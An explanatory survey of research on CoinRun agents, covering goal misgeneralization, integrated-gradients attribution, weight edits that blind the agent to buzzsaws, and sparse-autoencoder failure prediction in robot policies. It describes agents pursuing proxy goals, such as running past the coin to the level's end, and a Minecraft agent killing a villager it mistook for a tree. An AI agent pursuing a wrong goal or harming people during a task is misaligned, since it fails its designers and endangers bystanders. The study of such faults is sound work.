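# Correcting CoinRun agents: feature attribution compared with more varied training levels

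## CoinRun, its trained agents and what counts as correcting one

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers at OpenAI built to study generalization in reinforcement learning, the method of training a program by rewarding what it achieves. An agent practises on some levels of the game, and researchers then measure how it does on others. The game has since become a test case for what a trained agent is aiming at, because one agent could detect coins but did not pursue them. Researchers examining that agent found a feature, a direction in the network's internal activations, that responded clearly to coins. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, then ran the same published agent on levels where the coin lay somewhere new, and it went straight past the coin to the end of the level unless it happened to bump into it.

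Researchers have tried to correct faults in CoinRun agents by finding and changing the responsible features inside the network, or by training on more varied levels. Comparing the two methods requires some background on the game and its agents, and a fairly strict definition of a correction.

### The game and its two versions

Every CoinRun level starts the agent's character at the far left and puts a single coin at the far right. The space between them contains platforms, crates, stationary buzzsaws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms with lava at the bottom. Touching a hazard kills the character at once. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019), the only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The agent earns nothing for moving right, staying alive or reaching the end wall. The level ends when the character dies,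 when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. An optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps.

A program builds each CoinRun level from a number called a seed, a technique known as procedural generation. The program picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always gives the same level, so experimenters can train an agent on a fixed set of, say, 500 levels and test it on others from the same generator. They can also train an agent without restricting the set of levels. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the post that announced the game, an agent trained this way sees roughly 2 million levels, each once.

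The agent receives a color image of 64 by 64 pixels, centered on its character. A single image does not show how fast the character is moving, which matters during a jump, so the original CoinRun paints two small squares in the upper left corner of the frame, one for horizontal velocity and one for vertical. Agents can also learn from several frames at once, or with a memory, but they learned fastest with the painted squares.

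*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the second version of the game as part of Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games. This version leaves out the squares that show velocity, which makes the game significantly harder, although the *Procgen Benchmark* software has an optional setting that paints velocity into the frame for certain games. The suite also contains Maze, the other game that matters for work on wrongly learned goals, in which a mouse looks for one piece of cheese in a maze of 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells.

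The difference between the versions has complicated one comparison. The published agent with the coin feature had trained on the original game, while the levels with the moved coin came from the Procgen version. Jacob Hilton, one of Procgen's authors, pointed this out in a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adding that the frames were less familiar to the agent than its testers may have realized. Hilton still had no doubt that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. The testers had also trained their own agents on the Procgen version, and these behaved the same way, so the missing squares cannot be the whole explanation.

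### One network, two outputs

The agents in these experiments learn through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm, and produce two outputs. The policy, or actor, gives a probability for each available action, and the agent samples its next action from those probabilities. The value function, or critic, gives a single number that estimates the reward still to come, with later reward counting slightly less. The usual discount in CoinRun is 0.999 per step, so a coin 50 steps away counts for about 95 percent of its full value and a coin 500 steps away about 61 percent. Since the coin is the only reward, the critic's number amounts to an estimated chance of getting the coin, discounted for delay.

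Training runs in rounds. In each round, the agent plays 256 steps in each of many copies of the game. For every step, the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than the critic estimated. It then adjusts the network's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm gives no extra credit for pushing an action's probability more than 20 percent beyond its value at the start of the round, which keeps one lucky batch from changing the policy too much. It also trains the critic by minimizing the squared error between its estimates and the returns that followed.

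The critic therefore shapes the policy during training but plays no part in choosing actions once the agent plays. In the agents from *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the policy and the value estimate are computed from the same image-processing layers. The value function can use a coin-detecting feature in those layers even if the policy does not. This partly explains the opening puzzle, since a feature that raises the value estimate may not affect what the agent does.

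There is also reason to expect the two outputs to rely on different information. The remaining reward depends on the particular level and how much of it is left, while the decision to jump over the buzzsaw ahead mostly does not. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that PPO agents trained on more Procgen levels, from 200 up to 10,000, generalized better but ended training with larger errors in their value estimates. This fits the idea that the features needed for a good policy are not enough for predicting value accurately. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the actor and critic separate networks. Compared with a shared network, the actor's features carried 20 percent less information about which training level the agent was in, and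 the critic's carried 35 percent more. According to *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), a shared network lets useful features serve both purposes but causes interference between the two training objectives.

The disagreement can become visible on unfamiliar levels. Koch and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character can walk through. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin normally is, but the agent kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there.

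### Two ways to fail on a new level

Koch and colleagues say that an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict its behavior. They do not assume that the network represents the goal explicitly, so whether anyone can find it in the network is a separate question.

A proxy goal is one that earns full reward in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe the proxy and the true goal as reward functions that favor similar behavior in most training situations and radically different behavior in some new ones. In CoinRun, "get to the right-hand end" is a proxy for "get the coin". An agent that pursues it on a standard level collects the full reward, so training on such levels does not correct it. A distinguishing level is one where pursuing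 the proxy earns less than pursuing the intended goal, such as a level with the coin on a side platform halfway along. The formal definition is slightly looser because a policy that is perfect by the proxy's standard might still pick up the coin on its way. It requires only that at least one such policy falls short on the true goal.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills on new levels but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. The standard example is the CoinRun agent that clears the gaps, dodges the saws and runs past the coin to the end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that this can happen even when the designer's specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates this with CoinRun, where the agent received reward if and only if it collected the coin, yet still learned to go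 to the end. The problem therefore differs from exploiting a badly written reward, which earns the agent a high score on that reward. When the CoinRun agent ignores the coin, it scores poorly on the same reward it was trained on.

A capability failure is easier to recognize, because the agent dies or gets stuck, whatever its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues) illustrates this in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the frames the agent receives. The coin has not moved, but the agent's skills do not carry over to the altered images.

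It matters which of the two has occurred, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other, or make it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings. Improving the model makes the agent more competent, but if its goal is wrong, it also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that gets better at jumping may run past more coins.

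The two failures are also harder to count than to define. Koch and colleagues record a capability failure when the agent reaches neither the coin nor the end, and a goal failure when it misses the coin but reaches the end. If an agent dies halfway, we can't tell which goal it was pursuing, and an agent that runs into the coin on its way to the end counts as a success. Goal failures can become rarer just because agents die more often, so each rate is hard to interpret without the other.

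### Two kinds of diversity

CoinRun levels have a great deal of layout diversity (variation in platforms, obstacles and enemies) but essentially no goal-position diversity (variation in where the rewarded object is). The Procgen paper by Cobbe and colleagues does not include the coin's position in its list of what the CoinRun generator controls, which covers the number and types of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and types of obstacles.

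Training on more varied layouts makes agents much better at completing new levels. In the original CoinRun paper by Cobbe and colleagues, agents trained on 100 levels completed 99.4 percent of those levels but only 66.6 percent of new ones. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the same type of network completed about 98 percent of both. But the coin was at the far right in the new levels too, so the benchmark can't distinguish an agent that heads for the coin from one that heads for the end of the level.

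To set a floor for scores in Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with their observations masked out. In CoinRun, these agents scored 5 out of a possible 10, so they got the coin on about half of the levels without seeing anything. Presumably they had learned to run right and jump.

Training on more layouts does not correct the agent's goal either. Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, and the agents still ignored the coin when it was moved. They argue that goal misgeneralization even requires a diverse training environment, because without one, agents tend to memorize simple action sequences instead of learning a robust skill that they could use to pursue the wrong goal.

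Goal-position diversity is a separate setting that designers can adjust. In standard Maze the cheese can be anywhere, so Koch and colleagues had to put it in the upper right corner of every training maze to produce goal misgeneralization. The original CoinRun paper includes a variant with several coins scattered at random across the platforms, but it is a much harder game in which the agent has to explore and retrace its steps. Agents trained on that variant for 2 billion steps, compared with 256 million for ordinary CoinRun.

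### What an intervention can achieve

Researchers have intervened on these agents in many ways and reported different kinds of success. Some interventions *reveal* a fault by showing that the agent does something unintended. Moving the coin does this without examining the network. *Explaining* a fault means identifying what in the network or its training produces the behavior, well enough to predict the effect of a further change.

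An intervention *degrades* the agent if it takes an ability away, for example by making the agent blind to buzzsaws. This can be good evidence for an explanation if the agent then fails at the predicted thing and at little else, but it still leaves the agent worse. An intervention *steers* the agent if it makes the agent go where the experimenter chooses, for example by altering the network's activations while it runs. Steering shows control over behavior, but somebody has to know where the agent should go and set the intervention to send it there.

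To *correct* an agent is to change it so that it does what was intended where it previously failed, without losing ability elsewhere. An agent that ignores the coin is corrected if it collects the coin on distinguishing levels more often than it would by accident, dies or gets stuck no more often than before, and still completes ordinary levels. A change in training may correct an agent even if nobody knows why it works, and a good explanation of a failure may not show how to fix it.

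It also matters whether an intervention repairs an existing agent or produces a new one. Weight edits, activation edits and further training all start from the agent that has the fault. When Koch and colleagues varied how often the coin appeared in a random place, they trained a new agent for each setting and left the original coin-ignoring agent as it was. Training a new CoinRun agent takes only about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The larger drawback is that separately trained agents may differ internally in many ways, so an improvement in behavior can't be traced to a particular feature. An edit changes something known and leaves the other weights alone. A new agent can still meet the standard for a correction if it does better than the old one on the same levels, but the correction is then to the training procedure.

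## Using attribution to find what a CoinRun agent misperceives

To edit a fault out of a trained network, someone first has to find the part responsible for it. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI looked for such parts in a CoinRun agent using attribution, which divides a network's output among its inputs or internal features to show how much each contributed. Work on the internals of CoinRun agents began with this study. The agent the researchers published is the one that later ran past the moved coin, but at the time they wanted to know why it occasionally died and whether its network ever detected objects that weren't there.

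### An agent designed for inspection

The researchers trained the agent on the original version of the game for about 2 billion time steps, nearly eight times as long as Cobbe and colleagues had trained theirs. It failed about 1 in 200 levels. In a test of 10,000 levels, the failure rate was somewhat higher, at 0.73 percent. Buzzsaws caused about half of those failures.

The researchers also simplified the network to make it easier to interpret, cutting the number of convolutional layers in an existing design from 12 to 5. Each convolutional layer runs its own set of small pattern detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. Of all their changes, this cut seemed to matter most. The detectors for whole objects ended up together in the third layer, called layer 2b, instead of spread over several layers. The earlier layers seemed mostly to detect memorized arrangements of color,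 and the later layers mixed objects together in ways that were hard to decipher.

The agent has no memory, so it chooses each action from a single frame, with only the painted squares to show its velocity. The researchers left memory out to avoid having to visualize several frames at once. This made the agent easier to study, but it also accounts for some of the failures they later found.

### Dividing the value estimate among activations

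Attribution usually traces an output back to the pixels of the input image. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) argued that pixels are a poor unit for this, because the meaning of one pixel depends heavily on the others and changes with brightness or contrast. They instead applied attribution to the hidden layers of an image classifier, so they could ask whether the network's detection of a floppy ear had contributed to the label "Labrador retriever". The CoinRun researchers used the same approach to attribute the value function's output to hidden layer 2b.

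The calculation splits the network into two functions. A turns a frame x into the activations of layer 2b, and F turns those activations into the value estimate, so V(x) = F(A(x)). The simplest form of attribution multiplies each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the value estimate would change if that activation rose slightly. Olah and colleagues used this form, but it fails when an effect levels off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function that rises with its input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the method gives no credit to the function's only input.

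Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the gradient along the way. For layer 2b, the baseline is a layer in which every activation is zero. The attribution to one activation aᵢ is then

attribution to aᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

where a stands for all the activations in the layer and α scales them up together from zero to their full size. In practice, the researchers averaged the gradient at ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

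As a toy example of how the parts add up, suppose the layer had only two activations, c for coins and s for buzzsaws, and the rest of the network computed F = 0.5 + 0.3 × min(c, 1) − 0.1 × s. In a frame where c = 2 and s = 1, the value estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.7. The baseline F(0) is 0.5, so the difference to explain is 0.2.

- For the coin, the gradient is 0.3 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, which averages 0.15. Multiplied by the activation of 2, this gives an attribution of +0.3.
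- For the buzzsaw, the gradient is −0.1 all the way. Multiplied by the activation of 1, this gives −0.1.

The two attributions sum to 0.2, which equals V(x) − F(0). The simple method would have given the coin 0 and the buzzsaw −0.1, as if the frame were worse than the baseline.

The attributions always sum to the difference from the baseline, a property called completeness. In the CoinRun agent, F(0) was of the same order as the average value estimate, so the researchers could read a positive attribution as good news about the level and a negative one as bad news.

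### From thousands of numbers to a few named features

Each frame produces an attribution for every channel at every position in the layer, which is too many for a person to read. The researchers reduced them with non-negative matrix factorization, a standard technique for summarizing a large table as a few recurring patterns.

They sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play, computed the attributions, and arranged them in a table with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each of the layer's 32 channels. The factorization finds a small number of patterns across the channels such that every row is roughly a sum of those patterns in varying amounts. No amount may be negative, so one pattern can't cancel another. According to Olah and colleagues, this restriction makes the description of the data less efficient but seems to make the patterns more independent and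 meaningful.

The technique doesn't accept negative numbers, but attributions can be negative, so the researchers split each row in two. For example, the row for a position with an attribution of +0.03 in one channel and −0.02 in another becomes two rows, one containing 0.03 and 0 and the other containing 0 and 0.02.

Factorizing the attributions into just four patterns gave buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixed feature for the agent itself and enemies moving right. For comparison, factorizing the activations directly gave 16 patterns, many of which responded to the edges of walls, platforms, boxes or the screen. An activation shows only that the network responds to something, while an attribution also reflects whether the response matters to the value estimate. Each attribution pattern consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the procedure in effect picks out the channels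 that matter most.

The factorization doesn't label features with names such as "buzzsaw", so the researchers had to work out what each one detects. They first tried generating images that activate each feature as strongly as possible, which works well on networks trained on photographs. Beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network, this produced only clouds of color. They tried shifting the image during generation, penalizing extreme colors, and retraining the agent with randomly generated sprites or noisy images, but none of this helped. They attribute the failure to how little visual skill CoinRun requires. An agent can recognize everything it needs from small configurations of pixels, and these shortcuts behave unpredictably on images unlike those in the game.

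The researchers instead labeled each feature by hand, after looking at the image patches from real sampled frames where it responded most strongly. These labels are not fully reliable, because a feature's strongest responses may not be typical. For example, the top examples for the feature labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" all contain a buzzsaw, but during play the feature often responds to platforms without one.

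The finished interface plays back a whole run of the agent. Each frame shows the action the agent took and colored circles for the features, sized by how much each feature raises or lowers the value estimate.

### The coin feature

The researchers examined the coin feature more closely, using a version of the labeling method that treats each position in the frame separately. Unlike in most images, position carries meaning in CoinRun frames. The agent and its velocity squares always appear in the same places, so a single channel can have different functions at different positions.

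The coin feature responds strongly to coins in the right half of the frame. In the top left corner, it also responds strongly to the horizontal velocity square when that square is white, which means the agent is moving right at full speed. It barely responds to anything in the rest of the left half, because the agent always approaches the coin from the left, so no coin ever appears there.

The examples therefore don't fully justify the label "coin". All of them came from ordinary levels, so they don't show how the feature would respond to a coin that the agent had already passed. The positive attribution shows that the feature raises the value estimate, but not that the policy uses it to choose actions. The researchers also noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network could split the value it assigns between them in many ways.

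### Three deaths, step by step

The researchers used the interface to go through some of the agent's failures and could usually work out what had happened. They published three examples, which they describe as cherry-picked.

In one failure, the agent is in mid-air when a moving enemy passes in front of a buzzsaw and hides it. The agent drifts too far right, and when the buzzsaw reappears, the agent can't avoid it in time. In another, the agent jumps toward a platform that drops below the edge of the frame during the jump. With the platform out of sight, the agent doesn't move far enough right and misses it.

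In the remaining example, the agent pressed down to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. Pressing down right after pressing up cancels a jump, but pressing down while standing on a box makes the character step off it.

According to the researchers, failures like these often result from the agent's lack of memory, often combined with bad luck, since the agent sometimes samples a poor action. Lack of memory explains the first two cases well, because a player who had seen the buzzsaw a moment earlier would know it was still there. It explains the box less well. The enemy was not hidden, and the game draws the character differently when it is about to jump, so a single frame may have contained everything the agent needed.

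None of the three failures is strictly a misperception. The buzzsaw was covered and the platform was out of the frame, so the network could not have perceived them. All three are also capability failures. A careful viewer might have diagnosed the hidden buzzsaw from the video alone. The attributions also show which objects the network was registering at each step, which helps rule out the possibility that it failed to recognize a visible buzzsaw.

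### Two hallucinations

To find real misperceptions, the researchers searched for frames with extreme values of the advantage, the gap between an outcome and the critic's value estimate. An extreme value means that either something surprising happened in the game or the estimate was wrong.

The search found two cases in which the network detected an object that wasn't there. In one, the value estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for one time step when the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. In the other, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent for one time step when the network mistook the character, which was gray-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the effect came from the character.

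The search catches such moments because they change the calculated advantage of an action. Ignoring later steps, which count for progressively less, this advantage is the discounted value of the next frame minus the value of the current one. When the false coin disappears, the advantage is 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98, or about −0.03, so a harmless action looks like a mistake. When the false buzzsaw disappears, it is 0.999 × 0.94 − 0.85, or about +0.09, so the action looks unexpectedly good. An error that lasted for many frames would show up only where it began and ended. The method is therefore best at finding brief errors, which are also the least likely to do harm.

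Neither hallucination affected what the agent did, and they explain only small inaccuracies in the value function. The policy also uses layer 2b, so a hallucinated buzzsaw could in principle make the agent jump at the wrong moment, but the researchers reported no case of this.

### How far to trust the attributions

The diagnoses of the hallucinations depend on the attributions being right, and there are reasons for caution. In the false buzzsaw frame, most of the features had large positive and large negative attributions at once, and a significant part of the total attribution didn't belong to any named feature. The researchers had no good explanation for this. Even in more ordinary frames, the buzzsaw feature sometimes had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it.

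Sundararajan and colleagues had met a general form of this difficulty, because no test of attribution they could think of separated a network's faults from the attribution method's. They instead listed properties that any good method should have, and argued that integrated gradients is the natural choice among the methods that have them. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples to the original claims that such properties single out integrated gradients, but they give further sets of conditions that do.

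A more practical concern is that an attribution can misstate the effect of changing the network or its input. Suppose a value estimate starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.2 only when a buzzsaw and an enemy are both present. Integrated gradients assigns −0.1 to each, but removing either one would restore the full 0.2. The attribution therefore understates the effect of removing the buzzsaw by half.

The mismatch can be much worse than that. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on all methods that, like integrated gradients, satisfy completeness and linearity. For model classes as rich as neural networks, someone who knows only the attributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the output would respond to a change in one feature. Adding more of a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output,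 and a feature with zero attribution may still affect it. This is partly because of the baseline, which makes the attribution depend on how the network behaves far from the input in question.

This worst-case result doesn't show that the CoinRun attributions are wrong. Olah and colleagues had their own doubts about attribution, but they found it more consistent between high-level features and the output than between pixels and the output, which favors the choice of layer 2b. Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest a simple alternative to attribution, changing the input and running the network again. For the false coin, one could paint over the yellow-brown shape and see whether the value estimate falls back to 95 percent. The CoinRun researchers reported no such check on either hallucination. Their main test of the method was to blind the agent to features they had identified, such as buzzsaws,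 and count how many deaths each hazard then caused.

### What the diagnoses suggest, and who tested it

In this search, the researchers explained a handful of incidents well, but they did not estimate how common each type is or correct the agent. They listed correcting rare failures as an open problem and asked whether editing could improve an agent "rather than merely degrading" it. Still, each diagnosis suggests a remedy, and other experiments come close to testing some of these remedies.

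Memory is the obvious candidate for fixing the errors with the hidden buzzsaw and the lost platform. Researchers can provide it by showing the agent several recent frames at once (frame stacking) or by using a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. When Cobbe and colleagues tried both in the original CoinRun paper, in place of the painted squares, the agents generalized somewhat worse. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues compared agents without memory to agents with four stacked frames and to recurrent agents. They found the results "fairly comparable" in general, although the recurrent agents did better in one game and were unstable in two others. *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2023) similarly found clear benefits from recurrence in only one of the Procgen games it tested, a maze chase called Chaser, and CoinRun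 is not among the games it names.

These results don't settle whether memory would have helped the agent avoid the hidden buzzsaw, because they all compare overall scores. The examined agent already completed about 99.5 percent of its levels. If memory prevented all its failures, its average score on Procgen's 10-point scale would rise by only 0.05. Halving the failures would mean about 25 deaths instead of 50 in 10,000 levels, a difference that is easy to miss when comparing learning curves. A proper test would train two agents that differ only in memory and run both many times on levels where a hazard disappears from view during a jump.

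An unfinished, undated draft called *Saliency as causality* describes directions in a CoinRun agent's memory that correspond to buzzsaws and to boxes. When the experimenters swapped the two, the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, although the draft gives no figures. This suggests that an agent with memory uses it to track hazards, but the experiment made the agent worse and didn't compare it with one that had no memory. To repair an agent, the draft proposes using a network that simulates the game to generate examples of the unwanted behavior, then training the agent further inside the simulation and penalizing that behavior. The experimenters had not tried this.

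To avoid unlucky draws, the agent could always take its most probable action instead of sampling, but the researchers didn't report trying this. In training, however, Cobbe and colleagues found that replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones improved its results on new levels. A larger view would also have kept the platform that dropped out of the frame visible, but that changes the game rather than the agent.

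The false coin and the false buzzsaw are reasons to vary the images more in training, so that the network can't rely on a few pixels of the right color. Two experiments varied the images for other purposes. The retraining with random sprites and noise was meant to produce clearer pictures of the features, and the researchers didn't say whether it reduced hallucinations. Cobbe and colleagues covered random rectangles of each frame with random colors while training on 500 levels. Their agents did better on new levels, but the study measured only how many levels the agents completed.

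In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) later found a more harmful misperception in a Minecraft agent by building a scene to provoke it. The agent, VPT, had learned to play from 70,000 hours of video and then from reinforcement learning. Vision networks often recognize objects by incidental features, so they placed a villager in brown clothes standing still under tree leaves. In roughly 30 percent of runs, the agent punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, though one could equally say that the agent kept its goal of chopping wood and misidentified the wood. VPT remembers about six seconds of play, so memory alone doesn't prevent this type of error.

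Jucys and colleagues also tried a fix. VPT often gives the attack action a probability above 99.99 percent when it faces a real tree, so they blocked the action whenever its probability was below 99 percent. The agent left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe. But it then got stuck trying to dig down through the grass, and could no longer complete the task it was trained for.

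## Editing the network's weights to remove a feature

The OpenAI researchers tested their interpretation of the CoinRun agent by making it worse in a way they could predict. If the agent avoids buzzsaws by using the feature they had labeled "buzzsaw obstacle", an agent that can't use this feature should die on buzzsaws more often, and from other causes about as often as before. They edited one copy of the agent to ignore the buzzsaw feature and another to ignore the feature for enemies moving left.

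### Projecting out a direction

At every position in the image, layer 2b outputs 32 numbers, one per channel. Together they form a vector a, and a feature is a direction v in the same 32-dimensional space. The next convolutional layer computes weighted sums of these numbers. To blind the agent to a feature, the researchers changed the weights so that this layer no longer responds to the part of a that points along v. They used the matrix

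P = I − vvᵀ / |v|²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and |v| is the length of v. Multiplying a vector by vvᵀ/|v|² gives the part of it that points along v, so P subtracts that part and keeps the rest.

Suppose the layer has only two channels and v = (3, 4). Then |v|² = 25, and the rows of P are (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36).

- The vector (3, 4) points exactly along v, so P sends it to (0, 0).
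- The vector (1, 0) points partly along v. P removes (0.36, 0.48) and leaves (0.64, −0.48).

A vector at right angles to v would stay the same.

Removing a direction that is spread over several channels can disturb other information in those channels, as the result for (1, 0) shows. Before the edit, the next layer received 1 from the first channel and 0 from the second. Now it receives a weaker signal from the first and a negative one from the second, which that channel could never have produced because this network sets negative activations to zero. This side effect hardly mattered in the CoinRun agent, because each feature consisted almost entirely of one channel. If v were (1, 0), P would set the first channel to zero and leave the second unchanged.

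To make the change permanent, the researchers built P into the weights of the next layer, which has a 32 by 32 weight matrix for each position in a 5 by 5 window. They multiplied all 25 matrices by P. Because v was nearly a single channel, this was roughly the same as setting 800 of the layer's 25,600 weights to zero. Layer 2b still computes the feature, but the later layers no longer receive it.

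The edit also tests whether the policy uses these features, which attributions to the value estimate couldn't show. The policy depends on the same later layers, so if the edited agent runs into buzzsaws, the policy must have been using the feature.

### What killed the edited agents

The researchers ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit when it failed. They also ran the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws, to measure how an agent completely blind to buzzsaws would perform. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent failed, by cause.

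| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Editing the weights to remove the buzzsaw feature raised buzzsaw deaths from 37 to 1,276 in 10,000 levels, while deaths from each of the other causes changed by at most 4. The policy therefore relied on the feature to avoid buzzsaws, but hardly at all to survive other dangers.

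The enemy edit was a little less selective. Deaths from left-moving enemies rose from 16 to 469, but deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, from 12 to 97. The researchers note that enemies can change direction, so the agent might miss an enemy moving left and hit it after it turns around. The two enemy features might also overlap somewhat, and the counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers concluded that the edits had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. For the enemy edit, this is true only if the extra deaths from right-moving enemies count as part of the intended blindness.

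### How blind the agent became

An increase from 0.37 to 12.76 percent looks like near-total blindness until one compares it with the invisible buzzsaws. When the original agent couldn't see buzzsaws at all, it died on them in 32.20 percent of levels. It presumably survived the rest because no buzzsaw lay in its way or because it happened to jump over the ones that did. The edit therefore produced

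(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) ≈ 39 percent

of the extra deaths that full blindness would cause. This doesn't mean that the edited agent missed 39 percent of buzzsaws. An approaching buzzsaw is in view for many frames, so the agent has several chances to react to it.

The researchers briefly tried repeating the procedure. Each new round has to remove a different direction, because the first projection leaves nothing along v. They couldn't get beyond about 50 percent blindness without harming the agent's other abilities, and concluded that the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

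The researchers had removed the network's residual connections, which would have let information skip layers, so all information about buzzsaws has to pass through layer 2b to reach the later layers. These other detectors must therefore lie in other directions of that layer. Of the 16 patterns in the layer's raw activations, two responded to buzzsaws, and one of those also responded to platforms. If the agent recognizes buzzsaws partly through a channel it also needs for landing on platforms, removing that channel would cause new failures. This would explain why the repeated edits stalled, though the researchers didn't report checking it.

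This kind of redundancy makes faults harder to edit out. The most prominent feature may be responsible for less than half of a behavior, and deleting it leaves the other detectors in place. Attribution did not reveal this problem because it measured how much the buzzsaw feature contributed in the intact network, not how well the network would perform without it.

### Breaking an agent and repairing one

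Both edits confirm what a feature does by removing one of the agent's abilities. Deleting a feature could correct an agent only if the feature did more harm than good, and the buzzsaw feature doesn't. In one frame, the network mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw. Deleting the buzzsaw feature might well have prevented this error, but it would have caused more than 1,200 additional deaths in 10,000 levels. A repair would have to change when the feature responds or what the agent does in response, which is harder than deleting the feature. The edits therefore didn't answer the researchers' question of whether editing could improve an agent.

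The unfinished CoinRun draft *Saliency as causality* also replaces one feature with another, rather than only deleting features. Whenever the agent's network would have moved its memory in the buzzsaw direction, the experimenters moved it in the box direction instead. This is an activation edit, like those other researchers made in a maze-solving agent, and it leads to a more specific prediction than deletion does. An agent that takes buzzsaws for boxes should try to land on them, whereas one that merely fails to notice them will sometimes run into them. The edited agent jumped onto buzzsaws more often, which fits mistaking them for boxes, but the draft gives no figures, so this is weak evidence. After another swap, involving chasms, the agent jumped to its death more often. The draft attributes this to the agent expecting to land on an island, but that would fit the opposite replacement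 better than the one described. These swaps also made the agent perform worse.

### Sparse features in newer agents

By 2026, researchers had a more powerful tool for finding features: the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Like the factorization of the CoinRun attributions, it produces directions that someone still has to interpret, but it can find thousands of them. If repairing agents required only better features, sparse autoencoders should have made it possible.

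Some of this work only observes the agent. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that sorts shapes into buckets according to one of two hidden rules and sees only whether the game accepts each move. The agent tries one rule and switches if the game rejects its move. One feature was active when the agent started by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that was right about half the time. The researchers analyzed saved activations from the trained agent, so they didn't test whether changing a feature would change how it plays.

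Most of the other studies examine vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn mainly from recorded demonstrations, while the CoinRun agent learns from reward. OpenVLA and π0.5 appear repeatedly, usually performing simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

Several researchers use sparse features to predict failure. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) asked whether these predictions would come early enough to be useful. They restored saved simulator states and let OpenVLA continue from each to find when an attempt had become practically hopeless. Before that point, a predictor using sparse features separated failures from successes with a score of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A cautious alarm setting caught 88 percent of failures in time but went off in 64 percent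 of successful attempts. A stricter setting cut false alarms to 14 percent but caught 33 percent of failures. They didn't use the warnings to change what the robot did.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, detected failures much better on π0.5 in simulation, scoring 0.991 on the same scale. Their detector scored no better than one that used all the activations (0.988), but it gave half as many false alarms and could identify the features behind each alarm. For example, it could show that the policy had chosen to close the gripper before detecting that the gripper was near the bowl. The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. The written diagnosis gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

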